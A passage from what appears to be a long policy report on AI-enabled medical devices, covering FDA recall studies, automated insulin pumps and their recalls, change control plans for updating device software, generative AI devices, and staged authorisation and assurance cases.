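*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, counted each recalled device once, and measured the time from authorisation to recall. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). Devices whose public documents did not show whether they had been clinically studied had 1.39 times the risk of recall at any given time of devices with a study. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also consistent with no difference or a somewhat lower risk. The paper still lists this as a risk factor because it required only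 an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

The raw numbers in the second study look much more like the first:

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a reported study were about three times as likely to have a recall. The ratio falls to 1.39 after adjustment for other differences between devices. One important difference is whether the device includes hardware. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, so their estimate of 2.8 may be too high.

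But 1.39 may be too low, because the model also adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers had already reported. If poor testing leads to problems that then lead to recalls, adjusting for them removes part of the effect of poor testing. The estimate may also be low because the model shrinks weak effects towards zero, which is a reasonable precaution with more than 30 candidate factors and only 43 recalled devices.

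Neither study can show that a trial would have prevented a recall. Companies that run trials may differ in other ways from those that don't. Recalls also depend on someone finding a fault, so a device that nobody checks will have none. A widely used device gives people more chances to find its faults, which may be one reason why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the 2025 study but had 92% of the recall events.

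A trial also catches only certain faults. Testing a retinal screener on 900 people could reveal that it misreads photographs, but not that a phone app released the next year drains a battery. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 85 of 113 recalls to software problems, including lost scans and scans sent to the wrong patients. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) traces half of the recalls it covers to the design of the device or its software. Engineers could find many such faults without enrolling patients. To find out how many, researchers would have to read each recall and judge which kind of test would have exposed the fault.

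### How automated insulin delivery works

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. If they get too little, their blood glucose rises and they can develop ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid that can kill. Too much insulin lowers their glucose and can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. The right dose changes with meals, exercise, illness and sleep, and for decades patients have had to work it out themselves.

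FDA approved the first system that took over part of this work, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, on 28 September 2016 for people aged 14 and over, according to *Study Design and Data Analysis of Artificial Pancreas Device Systems*. It is a semi-autonomous system that works like this:

1. **Sensor:** A small sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin. Users of the 670G had to calibrate it with a finger-prick test every 12 hours and whenever the pump asked (*Current Diabetes Technology*).
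2. **Algorithm:** Every five minutes, the software uses the readings to set a new rate of background insulin. Many newer systems also give extra doses to correct high glucose.
3. **Pump:** A motor pushes insulin through a fine tube under the skin.
4. **User input:** Before eating, the user enters the carbohydrates in the meal so that the pump can give a mealtime dose. Because of this step, *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* calls such systems "hybrid". Food raises glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it, so an algorithm that waited for the rise would be too late.
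5. **Fallback to manual mode:** When the algorithm reaches one of its limits, the pump goes back to rates that the user and clinic have programmed. The 670G did this if glucose stayed above 300 mg/dL for an hour or above 250 for three hours. (The usual target range is 70 to 180.) It also did so after too long at its highest or lowest automatic rate.

### The 670G in its trial and in clinics

The main trial of the 670G had no control group. It compared 30 adolescents and 94 adults with their own earlier results, over three months. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in the target range rose from 60% to 67% in adolescents and from 69% to 74% in adults, an increase of about 1.7 and 1.2 hours a day, respectively. Some of this gain could have come from the training and attention that participants received.

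Nobody in the trial had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. But 124 people over three months add up to only 31 years of use, so by the rule of three the true rate could have been as high as one severe event per ten years of use. The trial was also too short to show whether people would keep using the system.

Many people given automated insulin delivery systems stopped using them or never turned the automation on. In later clinic studies cited by *Closed-loop systems*, a review, 33% of adults stopped within 12 months and 30% of children stopped within six. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* cites a group of adults in which 31% never turned the automation on. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, 10 of 71 children gave up a hybrid system, and average time in automatic mode fell from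 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months.

The main reasons were sensor errors, too many alarms, and the work of pricking fingers and calibrating the sensor. Some people also had trouble with insurance or supplies, disliked wearing the equipment, or were disappointed by their results.

Selecting and preparing patients carefully may help them keep using automated insulin delivery. *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* reports that none of the children who moved to a hybrid system from injections dropped out, and that their automation was on about 86% of the time at one year. The clinic selected its patients and had them wear only the sensor for a week before starting the pump. The study can't show how much each of these steps contributed.

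### Did users reject the autonomy?

If people gave up the 670G because they didn't want a machine to control their insulin, they should often have switched the automation off themselves. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G* recorded 1,194 switches to manual mode, with these causes:

| Cause | Exits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The system reached a glucose or dosing limit | 697 | 58% |
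| The user turned off the automation or suspended the pump | 180 | 15% |
| Unidentified | 317 | 27% |

The system ended automated control nearly four times as often as users did. Even if users caused every exit whose cause was not identified, the system's own limits would still account for most exits.

Medtronic's next version, the 780G, did much better than the 670G, although it is more autonomous. It corrects high glucose by itself, which the 670G did not, and it sets off fewer alerts. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* found that 4,120 users spent 94% of the time in automated mode and left it about once a week. These figures may overstate the system's performance, since people who abandon a pump early contribute little data.

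Some people wanted automation enough to set up a system themselves. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed users of Loop, free software that connects a sensor and a pump. Only 3% are known to have stopped using it within six months, although another 11% stopped sending data and may have stopped using it too. This shows that automated dosing itself puts off few of the people who choose it, but it doesn't predict what an average patient would do, because Loop users are enthusiasts.

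The 670G probably lost users mainly because it gave them too much work. Fear of the technology also contributed, since it was among the reasons people gave. We can learn less from this case about resistance from professionals, because an insulin pump takes over work that patients do unpaid, whereas Sedasys threatened anaesthesiologists' fees.

### Recalls by the part that failed

Most of the main recalls from 2024 to 2026 involved equipment around the algorithm:

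| Part that failed | Recall | What could happen | Harm reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing algorithm | Tandem Control-IQ+, February 2025 | Too much or too little insulin after a gap in sensor readings | No figure in the record |
| Dosing algorithm | Tandem Control-IQ with Dexcom G7 sensor, August 2025 | An unexpected extra dose | No figure in the record |
| Other pump software | Tandem Mobi, October 2025 | A false motor fault stops insulin | 4 serious injuries |
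| Blockage detection | Tandem Mobi, November 2026 | A false alarm suspends insulin | 1,248 serious injuries |
| Phone app | Tandem t:connect for iPhone, March 2024 | The pump's battery runs down | 224 injuries |
| Pump hardware | Tandem t:slim X2, July 2025 | Faulty speaker wiring stops insulin | 59 injuries |
| Pump hardware | Insulet Omnipod 5, March 2026 | Insulin leaks inside the pump | 476 serious injuries |
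| Pump hardware | Insulet Omnipod, May 2026 | Insulin leaks just above the skin | 24 serious injuries |
| Glucose sensor | Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus, November 2025 | False readings | 7 deaths |

In February 2025, a fault affected version 7.9 of Tandem's insulin pump software. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL when the sensor lost or regained its connection, the software filled the gap with a wrong glucose trend and could dose insulin based on it. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists 63 pumps, and its *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists another 85. Tandem caught the fault before the full commercial launch on 18 March.

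The recall for the second algorithm fault covered about 800 times as many devices as the February recall. *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* (2025) describes unexpected correction doses in pumps paired with the G7 sensor, and RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) lists 122,958 devices. FDA still put this recall in Class II, below the February one, because a recall's class doesn't depend on the number of devices.

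**Hardware recalls.** The largest hardware recall covered 1,240,115 Omnipod 5 Pods (small disposable pumps that stick to the skin), according to RegDataLab's *Z-1797-2026 Class I Ongoing* (2026). The Pods could have a tear in their internal tubing, and FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice warns that insulin could leak without setting off any alarm. The algorithm doesn't detect the leak. According to the FDA record, it responds to rising glucose by delivering more insulin, and alerts the user only when glucose stays high and it has reached its delivery limit. In the second Omnipod recall, described in FDA's summer 2026 *Insulin Pump Recall* notice, the tear was outside the Pod and a user might notice wet skin or the smell of insulin.

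Safety features caused some of the problems. The Mobi monitors the current in its vibration motor to make sure it can alert the user, but a false reading from this check could shut down the whole pump, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*. In the t:slim X2, a wiring fault in the speaker did the same, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for that model. The Mobi's false blockage alarms, which Newsroom America (2026) reported in late November, suspend insulin delivery until the user responds, which may take hours if the user is asleep.

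Coucke-Haddad (2025), in *Diabète : des capteurs de glucose en continu rappelés d'urgence partout en France*, reports seven deaths linked to the faulty Abbott sensors. These deaths don't show that automated dosing is dangerous, because a false reading can also mislead someone who injects insulin by hand. But an algorithm removes one chance to catch the error, because it acts before the user has time to doubt the reading.

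Four other recalls had less serious or less clear consequences. Two involved Tandem's phone apps, in July 2025 and October 2026. In 2022 Tandem issued an update for several t:slim X2 faults, including one that FDA lists as "Unexpected Open Loop", apparently a loss of automation. In February 2026 Medtronic began a recall because its MiniMed pumps, including the 600 series to which the 670G belongs, can deliver too much insulin when the user holds them above the infusion site and too little when they are below it (FDA). That recall began more than nine years after the 670G's approval.

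Two of these 13 recalls therefore involved the dosing algorithm. This count can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because FDA's database contains many other pump recalls. The injury counts also don't show that algorithms are safer than tubing, because users may find algorithm errors harder to notice. A user may find wet insulin when a Pod leaks, but after one unnecessary dose from an algorithm, they may attribute the resulting low blood sugar to food or exercise and never report it.

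### Recalling a device that someone depends on

Insulin pumps contain only fast-acting insulin, so when one stops, the user has little insulin left in their body within a few hours. A recall therefore has to keep people supplied with insulin while it removes the fault.

A recall notice has to reach the person wearing the device. In February 2025 Tandem phoned every affected customer within a day of starting its recall, which was possible because the recall covered only 148 pumps. For more than a million Pods, Insulet used email, text messages and a press release. It now also sends a message when someone activates a Pod from an affected batch, so users are warned when they need to act.

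Patients can't rely on public warnings to arrive in time. Tandem wrote to Mobi users about the false motor fault on 6 October 2025. FDA's public notice appeared at least 30 days later, since it mentions FDA's decision on 5 November to put the recall in its most serious class. The first injury count can also be misleading. Express Scripts' *Medical Device Correction for Omnipod 5 Pods* relayed the March notice for the Omnipod, which listed 18 serious events. Five weeks later the figure was 476, though Insulet had added more batches by then, and publicity may have prompted more reports.

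The fallback depends on which part has failed. For the February 2025 algorithm fault, Tandem told users to turn off Control-IQ+ and let the pump run on its programmed rates. If the sensor fails, the user can do the same and check their glucose with finger pricks. If the pump itself fails, the user needs insulin pens or syringes and has to know what dose to inject.

These fallbacks can deteriorate without anyone noticing. After two years of automatic adjustment, a patient's programmed rates may be badly out of date, and the spare insulin may have expired. A clinic can check both at routine visits. It could also ask the patient to spend a day in manual mode once a year, with extra glucose tests, to see whether the rates still work.

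Sometimes the safest instruction is to keep using a faulty device. If the fault is rare and the replacement has not arrived, stopping an insulin pump can be riskier than wearing it. Tandem told people whose pumps might have faulty speaker wiring to keep using them unless the fault occurred, with phone alerts turned on and a backup ready.

Fixing a faulty update can take more than one attempt. Tandem released version 2.7 of its iPhone app on 12 February 2024. The app kept crashing and restarting, and the constant Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery. According to FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* app notice, the company told users in March to install version 2.7.1. In August it warned that batteries might still be running down after that update, and on 20 August it released version 2.8.2. Users had spent nearly five months with a fix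 that didn't fully work. Comparing battery life before and after the update in the first few hundred pumps might have revealed the remaining drain within days.

A new version can also replace one fault with another. On the Mobi, versions 7.6 and 7.7 had the false motor fault, version 7.9 misread glucose trends, and version 7.9.0.1 could give the unexpected dose. In October 2025 Tandem was telling users to install 7.9.0.2.

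Releasing an update to a small group first limits the damage, but a small group will miss rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 1,000 each month, a release to 148 pumps has about a 14% chance of revealing it in the first month. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 pumps. Both figures assume that someone recognises the fault when it happens.

**Confirming the fix** means checking the software version on each pump. Tandem asked users to complete an online form, but a completed form shows only that someone received the notice. If 90% of the 85,863 devices in the iPhone app recall had promptly received a working fix, about 8,600 would still have had the fault. At the injury rate of the first two months, those devices would have caused about 22 more injuries in the next two. The maker needs a list of the people who haven't updated, and should phone them or ask their clinics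 to.

FDA's public records don't show how much of a recall has been completed. A recall stays open until the maker has corrected or removed every product, so an open recall could have five users left to reach or 50,000. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recall events they studied were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

### When the maker ends support

Tandem offered Control-IQ+ free to eligible customers whose pumps were under warranty, according to Tandem Diabetes Care (2025). Limiting new features this way is reasonable, but a safety fix should go to every pump still in use. Buyers should ask for separate end dates for new features and safety fixes, because a pump can keep working after its warranty expires.

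If a maker ends support, the pump will keep running its last software, including any faults that nobody has found yet. A phone update may then break the app. The user also depends on the maker for supplies, and a lack of them can stop the pump being used much sooner, because an Omnipod user needs a new Pod every three days. When Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys, hospitals could go back to their usual sedatives, but a pump user has to get a prescription, insurance approval and training for a different system.

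A maker that plans to leave the market should therefore keep producing supplies, fixing dangerous faults and answering its emergency line until its users have switched. It should also ensure that manual mode works without a phone or a company server. Clinics can keep their own list of each patient's model and software version, in case the company closes and its contact list is lost.

The notice period should depend on how quickly clinics can move patients to a new pump. Suppose a clinic has 400 patients on a discontinued pump and can train 25 a month on a replacement. It will need 16 months, so a year's notice would leave 100 patients without a supported pump.

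## Authorising software that will change

Each fix for a recalled insulin pump, like each improvement its maker releases, creates a version of the software that did not exist when FDA authorised the pump. A trial measures one version on one group of patients, and its confidence interval accounts for chance in who enrolled but not for later changes. The interval for IDx-DR's sensitivity, for example, does not cover next year's version or a different camera. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) attributes the difficulty to approval itself, which regulators designed for a product that stays the same. Repeating a 900-patient trial for every version would be impractical for a maker that releases several a year.

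### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | What the original trial still shows |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic, while the model stays fixed | New cameras, older patients | How the model did under the old conditions |
| The model, because its maker retrains it | A retinal screener retrained on more photographs | How the earlier version did |
| The model, because it learns in use | Software that adjusts itself to each hospital | How it did before it adjusted |
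| A general-purpose model underneath the product | A medical assistant built on another company's language model | How the product did with the old model underneath |

The first kind of change is drift. Nobody decides to make it, so nothing prompts a new test, and the clinic itself has to check whether sensitivity has fallen. Retraining is easier to control because the maker knows when it happens and can test the new version before release.

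Software that learns in use can start to miss more disease if it gets feedback only on the patients it flags. Suppose a retinal screener with IDx-DR's accuracy sees 1,000 people, 50 of whom have disease that needs a specialist. It flags 132 people, and an eye doctor finds that 88 of them are healthy. If the software learns from the eye doctor's reports, it will be corrected for those 88 false positives but not for the six or seven patients it missed, because they never saw the eye doctor. It would then flag fewer people and miss more disease, even as the share of its positive results that were right went up. Two clinics that started with the same software could also end up with different versions, neither of which anyone has tested.

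In the fourth case the maker may not know that anything has changed. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products, and its supplier can update it for reasons unrelated to medicine. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes rerunning a standard test every night, a check the firm proposed to FDA in 2024. If a product normally gets 950 of 1,000 stored cases right, chance alone would rarely move the score by more than about 14, so a fall to 930 would probably stand out the next morning. But by then patients would have used the new version for a day. A safer option is a contract that keeps the old model running until the maker has tested the new one, provided it also states how long the supplier will keep the old one available.

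### A change plan, step by step

A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current edition 2025) sets out what the agency wants in a plan. A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA authorises the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

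A hypothetical retinal screener detects disease in 87% of people who have it and clears 91% of healthy people. Its maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms.

1. **Planned changes.** The maker will retrain the model on new photographs from the cameras it already supports, at most twice a year, and give every customer the same version. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, and they must stay within the intended use, so this plan could not add screening for glaucoma. The maker also has to state whether a person approves each update or the software installs it by itself, and whether versions can differ between clinics. FDA will consider automatic updates but suggests setting boundaries on them.
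2. **Test protocol.** Version 1 and the retrained candidate both analyse photographs of 400 people with the disease and 1,000 without. The developers have never seen these photographs, and three experts have graded them.
3. **Acceptance limits.** The maker fixes these before it trains anything. Here, sensitivity can't be more than three points below version 1's, nor specificity more than two points below, both with 95% confidence. In people aged 75 or over, measured sensitivity can't fall by more than five points.
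4. **Impact assessment.** The main benefit is fewer needless referrals. The main risk is that a model trained to flag fewer people will miss faint disease, perhaps more often in older patients, whose photographs tend to be less clear. The separate limit for that group addresses this risk.
5. **Release and rollback.** Ten clinics get the update first. If it can't read more than 70 of their first 1,000 patients, when 50 would be normal, they go back to version 1. Every result carries its version number, so that the clinics can find and recheck the patients whom a faulty version cleared.

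The candidate gets these results:

| Limit | Version 1 | Candidate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, everyone | 348 of 400 (87.0%) | 344 of 400 (86.0%) | Pass |
| Specificity, everyone | 910 of 1,000 (91.0%) | 935 of 1,000 (93.5%) | Pass |
| Sensitivity, aged 75 or over | 68 of 80 (85.0%) | 62 of 80 (77.5%) | Fail |

The first row depends on the patients on whom the two versions disagree. Suppose that, of 400 people with disease, 12 were flagged only by version 1 and eight only by the candidate. The measured loss is 4/400, or one percentage point, with a standard error of about √20/400, or 1.1 points. The upper 95% limit on the loss is therefore 1 + 1.645 × 1.1, or about 2.8 points, just within the three that the plan allows.

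The loss among older patients involves only six people, so it could be chance. The maker still can't release the candidate under its plan, because it fixed that limit in advance to rule out such arguments. FDA would treat a release as a deviation from the plan, which generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", meaning the maker may not legally sell it. The maker can retrain with more photographs of older people, apply for authorisation in the ordinary way, or keep version 1.

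Published accounts of real updates are rare. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Fibresolve, software that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from a CT scan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 when those are missing, as they were for 29 of the 300 test patients. Among the 83 patients with the disease, version 2 found 37 and version 1 found 34. Version 2 also did slightly better on the other 217. Both differences could be due to chance. The maker's staff co-wrote the paper, which treats the update as a modest gain.

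The plan allowed Fibresolve a margin of ten percentage points, which is generous for a device that finds 41% of cases. With results this precise, an update that found four fewer patients than version 1 would probably have passed, even though it would have lost about one in eight of the cases version 1 detected. Buyers should judge the margin as a share of the device's current detection rate.

### How small losses add up

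The invented plan above allows an update to lower sensitivity by one point. If the maker compares each update with the version just before it, each one can lower it by another point. Ten such updates over five years would all be permitted, yet together they would lower sensitivity from 87% to 77%, as much as new cameras did in the earlier monitoring example.

A fixed reference version prevents this. The maker keeps version 1 in working order and compares every candidate with it. Suppose that each update really does cost one point and that every test is as precise as the first:

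| Update | True sensitivity | Chance of passing against the previous version | Chance of passing against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 86% | 56% | 56% |
| 2nd | 85% | 56% | 23% |
| 3rd | 84% | 56% | 5% |
| 4th | 83% | 56% | 0.5% |

US law fixes the reference version in one situation. A company seeking 510(k) clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a change plan must use the version FDA authorised before any planned changes. But once FDA has cleared an updated version in a later application, companies can compare their products with that version, so the standard can still fall with each new clearance.

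A fixed reference isn't enough if the clinic has changed too. If new cameras cut version 1's own sensitivity to 77%, a candidate at 76% would be only one percentage point worse and could pass. The plan also needs an absolute minimum sensitivity, such as 82% on photographs from the cameras clinics use now.

### Testing on the same patients again

After the failure in older patients, the maker will be tempted to adjust the model and retest it on the same 1,400 people. The maker now knows which of them the model got wrong, so it can fix those cases without improving the model for anyone else.

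Scores rise even if the developers never look at individual cases. Suppose they train 20 candidates, all one percentage point less sensitive than version 1, and test them on the same 400 people with the disease. If any two versions disagree about 5% of those people, as in the example above, the best of the 20 will score about 1.5 points above its true sensitivity by luck. It will therefore appear about half a point more sensitive than version 1 despite being a point less sensitive.

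The remedy is to choose between candidates on one set of patients and test only the winner on a second set, which someone outside the development team keeps sealed. If the winner fails, the next candidate must be tested on new patients. If 12% of people screened have the disease, finding 400 cases means grading about 3,300 people.

Fibresolve's makers tested version 2 on the same 300 patients as version 1, but did not train it on those patients' data. This is a reasonable way to get a precise comparison for a single change specified in advance. Results from the same 300 patients would be much less convincing for a fifth or sixth version.

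### How many devices have a plan

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two studies seem to have counted different sets of devices, since the first averages about 265 a year. On either count, most makers that want to change a device significantly still need a new application.

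The plans are only partly public. Dabek and colleagues looked for each plan's list of changes, protocol, impact assessment and arrangements for telling users, and found all four for 72% of the devices. A hospital that buys one of the other devices should ask the maker for the missing parts.

It is harder to find out whether makers use their plans. An authorised plan allows a company to retrain its software, but the company may never do so. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* also notes that outsiders have little way to tell whether plans save the time their sponsors hoped for. Dabek and colleagues call the low numbers a missed opportunity and think there are unidentified barriers. Two possible barriers are that a company has to predict its own improvements and that changing the plan usually requires a new application.

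### Generative devices and the "competency" debate

A plan for software changes works best when the maker controls the changes and can grade the software's answers as right or wrong. Generative AI often meets neither condition. In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA asks how it should handle this. The paper is not guidance, and it leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority to carry out the ideas it discusses.

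The agency would rate a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It would then assess the device somewhat as doctors are assessed, an approach FDA calls competency-based. The first stage would be a set of standard tests covering ten areas listed by Innolitics, including recognising emergencies, staying within the device's task, admitting uncertainty and calculating doses. The second stage would test the device in more realistic conditions, ranging from old patient records, through "shadow" use in which staff never see the output, to a prospective study, which FDA might not always require. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the maker would have to evaluate the finished product and couldn't rely on tests of the foundation model.

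The case for this approach is that nobody can test every question a patient might type, just as no exam covers every case a doctor might meet. But an exam is weaker evidence about a model than about a doctor. A doctor who passes has also spent years treating patients under supervision, and we know roughly which mistakes such doctors make. A model can pass because the questions were in its training data, and FDA acknowledges that public tests have this problem. A doctor's knowledge also changes slowly, while a supplier can replace a model overnight. Repeating the exam after every change would deal with this last problem, so standard tests are worth having even if they can't replace the clinical stage.

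In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) considers the proposal less new, because its two stages are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. She also writes that FDA has skipped the question of how a maker should set acceptance criteria when outputs vary. That omission matters because change plans depend on such criteria.

How to grade a model's answers is also unsettled. Because experts are slow and expensive, developers increasingly use one language model to judge another's answers. FDA would expect such a judge to be independent, as a human expert should be. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the change-plan guidance sets no thresholds for validating these judges, and cites early evidence that judges from different model families share errors. If a maker picks its updates with an AI judge and then tests them with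 a similar one, it repeats the mistake of reusing a test set. The paper therefore proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge helped to select.

FDA asks how device makers should detect changes that start with a supplier, and which of those changes should need its permission first, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Suppliers could also file confidential details of their models with the agency for device makers to cite. Filing would be voluntary, and suppliers have little reason to do it unless their customers insist.

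These questions are starting to arise in practice. The US health department told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Innolitics counts one generative AI device, UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. The department and Innolitics may disagree because UpDoc uses a language model to talk to the patient, while a fixed protocol governs what it does.

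### Other rules in preparation

FDA's broader guidance on AI devices throughout their life, which includes plans for detecting drift, has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency wants to finish it and publish a draft on generative AI in the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Those dates may slip, since FDA first proposed change plans in a 2019 discussion paper and didn't issue final guidance on them until December 2024, though Covington notes that it had authorised individual plans as early as 2020.

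The September 2026 draft on surgical robots is about machines that assist a surgeon. Kelly lists response delays, instrument control, software and training among the draft's topics. FDA gave autonomous functions a separate workshop, so the draft is of limited help to a company whose robot would make its own decisions. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a surgical society's white paper, supports change plans for such products because repeated applications could delay useful improvements.

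Britain is trying out rules on real products in the AI Airlock, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened in 2024. Companies and the regulator work together there on problems that existing rules handle badly. The first group included a service that monitors AI in hospitals for drift and a Philips tool that drafts summaries of radiology reports. Taking part does not authorise a product. In October 2026, British and American officials were still discussing how to fit their frameworks to generative AI, RAPS reported in *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

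The European Union's AI Act adds requirements to those in device law. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device, which covers most medical AI. The text adopted in 2024 applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed applying them through device law instead. A company planning a launch in 2027 or 2028 will need to confirm which date applies to its product. The Act has its own version of a change plan, under which a change doesn't require a new assessment if the maker described it in advance and the first assessment covered it.

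### Authorisation in stages or with an end date

A change plan covers only changes that the maker foresees. A regulator could also authorise less at first, or for a limited time, and extend the permission as evidence arrives. The FDA raises part of this idea by asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

In the first stage, a retinal screener might be used in ten clinics where a person also reads every photograph. If it cleared 3,000 people without a serious miss, the rule of three would justify moving to more clinics and checking only a sample. Full authorisation could then last three years and be renewed based on current results. Oxipit introduces ChestLink at each hospital in a similar way, and Utah set review stages for Doctronic, but neither arrangement is a condition of an FDA authorisation.

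An end date on authorisation would mainly change who has to act. Under present rules, a device stays on sale until someone shows that it has a problem. If authorisation expired, the maker would have to measure the device's current performance to keep selling it.

Innolitics supports collecting less evidence before sale and more after it, arguing that a trial shows performance at only one point in time and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. The firm sells help with FDA applications and monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Lenz writes that in her experience FDA has been reluctant to accept this approach, although its guidance has long allowed it. The agency is now testing something similar in a pilot called TEMPO. Participants, including one that provides therapy through an AI voice agent, can collect data from real use without premarket authorisation.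 The approach depends on good monitoring after sale. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working but that "that's not always happening".

Cost is the most obvious objection to staged and expiring authorisation. Ten clinics that each screen 100 people a month would reach 3,000 cleared patients in under four months, but three such clinics would need almost a year. A fixed end date would therefore be hardest on small companies and rarely used devices, because a device that worked well might still lose its authorisation for lack of data. Tying each stage to a number of patients, with a generous time limit, would reduce this problem. Several makers could also share one sealed set of test patients, which would cut costs and let buyers compare products.

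Makers also need to know that they will still have a product to sell in three years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access and discourage investment. It would help if the regulator published the renewal test on the day of authorisation, because a company could then check its own results every month. The regulator could still take too long to decide on the renewal.

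Europe has already had trouble with expiring device certificates. They last at most five years, and under the new device regulation thousands of older ones were due to lapse before notified bodies could review the products again. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, because hospitals might otherwise have run short of devices. The Commission has since proposed dropping the five-year limit.

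Letting an authorisation lapse can do more harm than the fault the lapse is meant to prevent. In the earlier example of clinics with new cameras, the software still found 38 or 39 of the 50 people with disease each month after its sensitivity fell. If it stopped working on its expiry date, clinics without a human reader would find none of these people until they hired a reader. An insulin pump that switched itself off would do far more harm. Expiry should therefore stop sales to new customers first, while existing users continue with the last version that passed its tests and, where possible, have a person check the results. Patients would keep the device, and the maker would still lose money every month until it produced the evidence.

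## Writing an assurance case that covers deployment

An assurance case takes a clinic group's separate findings on the task, the trial, the budget, the contract and the monitoring plan and joins them into one argument. A reader can then see which conclusions depend on which findings and what has to happen if a finding turns out to be wrong.

### The parts of the argument

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines the parts of an assurance case under a method called Assurance 2.0. A claim states that something has a certain property, for example that a train is safe. Evidence is a document or result that establishes a relevant fact. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, and side claims give reasons for trusting that rule. A defeater is a doubt about or objection to any of these. Most cases also contain unproven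 assumptions.

Suppose a clinic claims that its retinal software finds at least 85% of people with disease. Its evidence is the maker's trial, in which the software found 87%, and it argues that the trial's clinics were like its own. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a local audit in which the software found only 74%. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, such as learning that the clinic uses a different camera. Undercutting defeaters are easy to miss because nothing has visibly gone wrong. The Sedasys trial compared the machine with midazolam, so hospitals that already used anaesthesiologists had an undercutting defeater from the start.

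The writers of an assurance case can answer a defeater with more evidence, change the system so that the problem matters less, or openly accept it as a "residual doubt", according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

### Published methods and the evidence for them

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives machine learning developers a method with six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a template argument that the developer fills in. For deployment, the developer has to list the key assumptions, monitor them in use, predict the model's errors and show that the wider system stays safe when those errors happen. In one example, a retinal system advises a hospital's clinicians for six months while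 they can still overrule it. The method takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, which applies it to automatic braking for pedestrians, includes 34 pieces of safety evidence.

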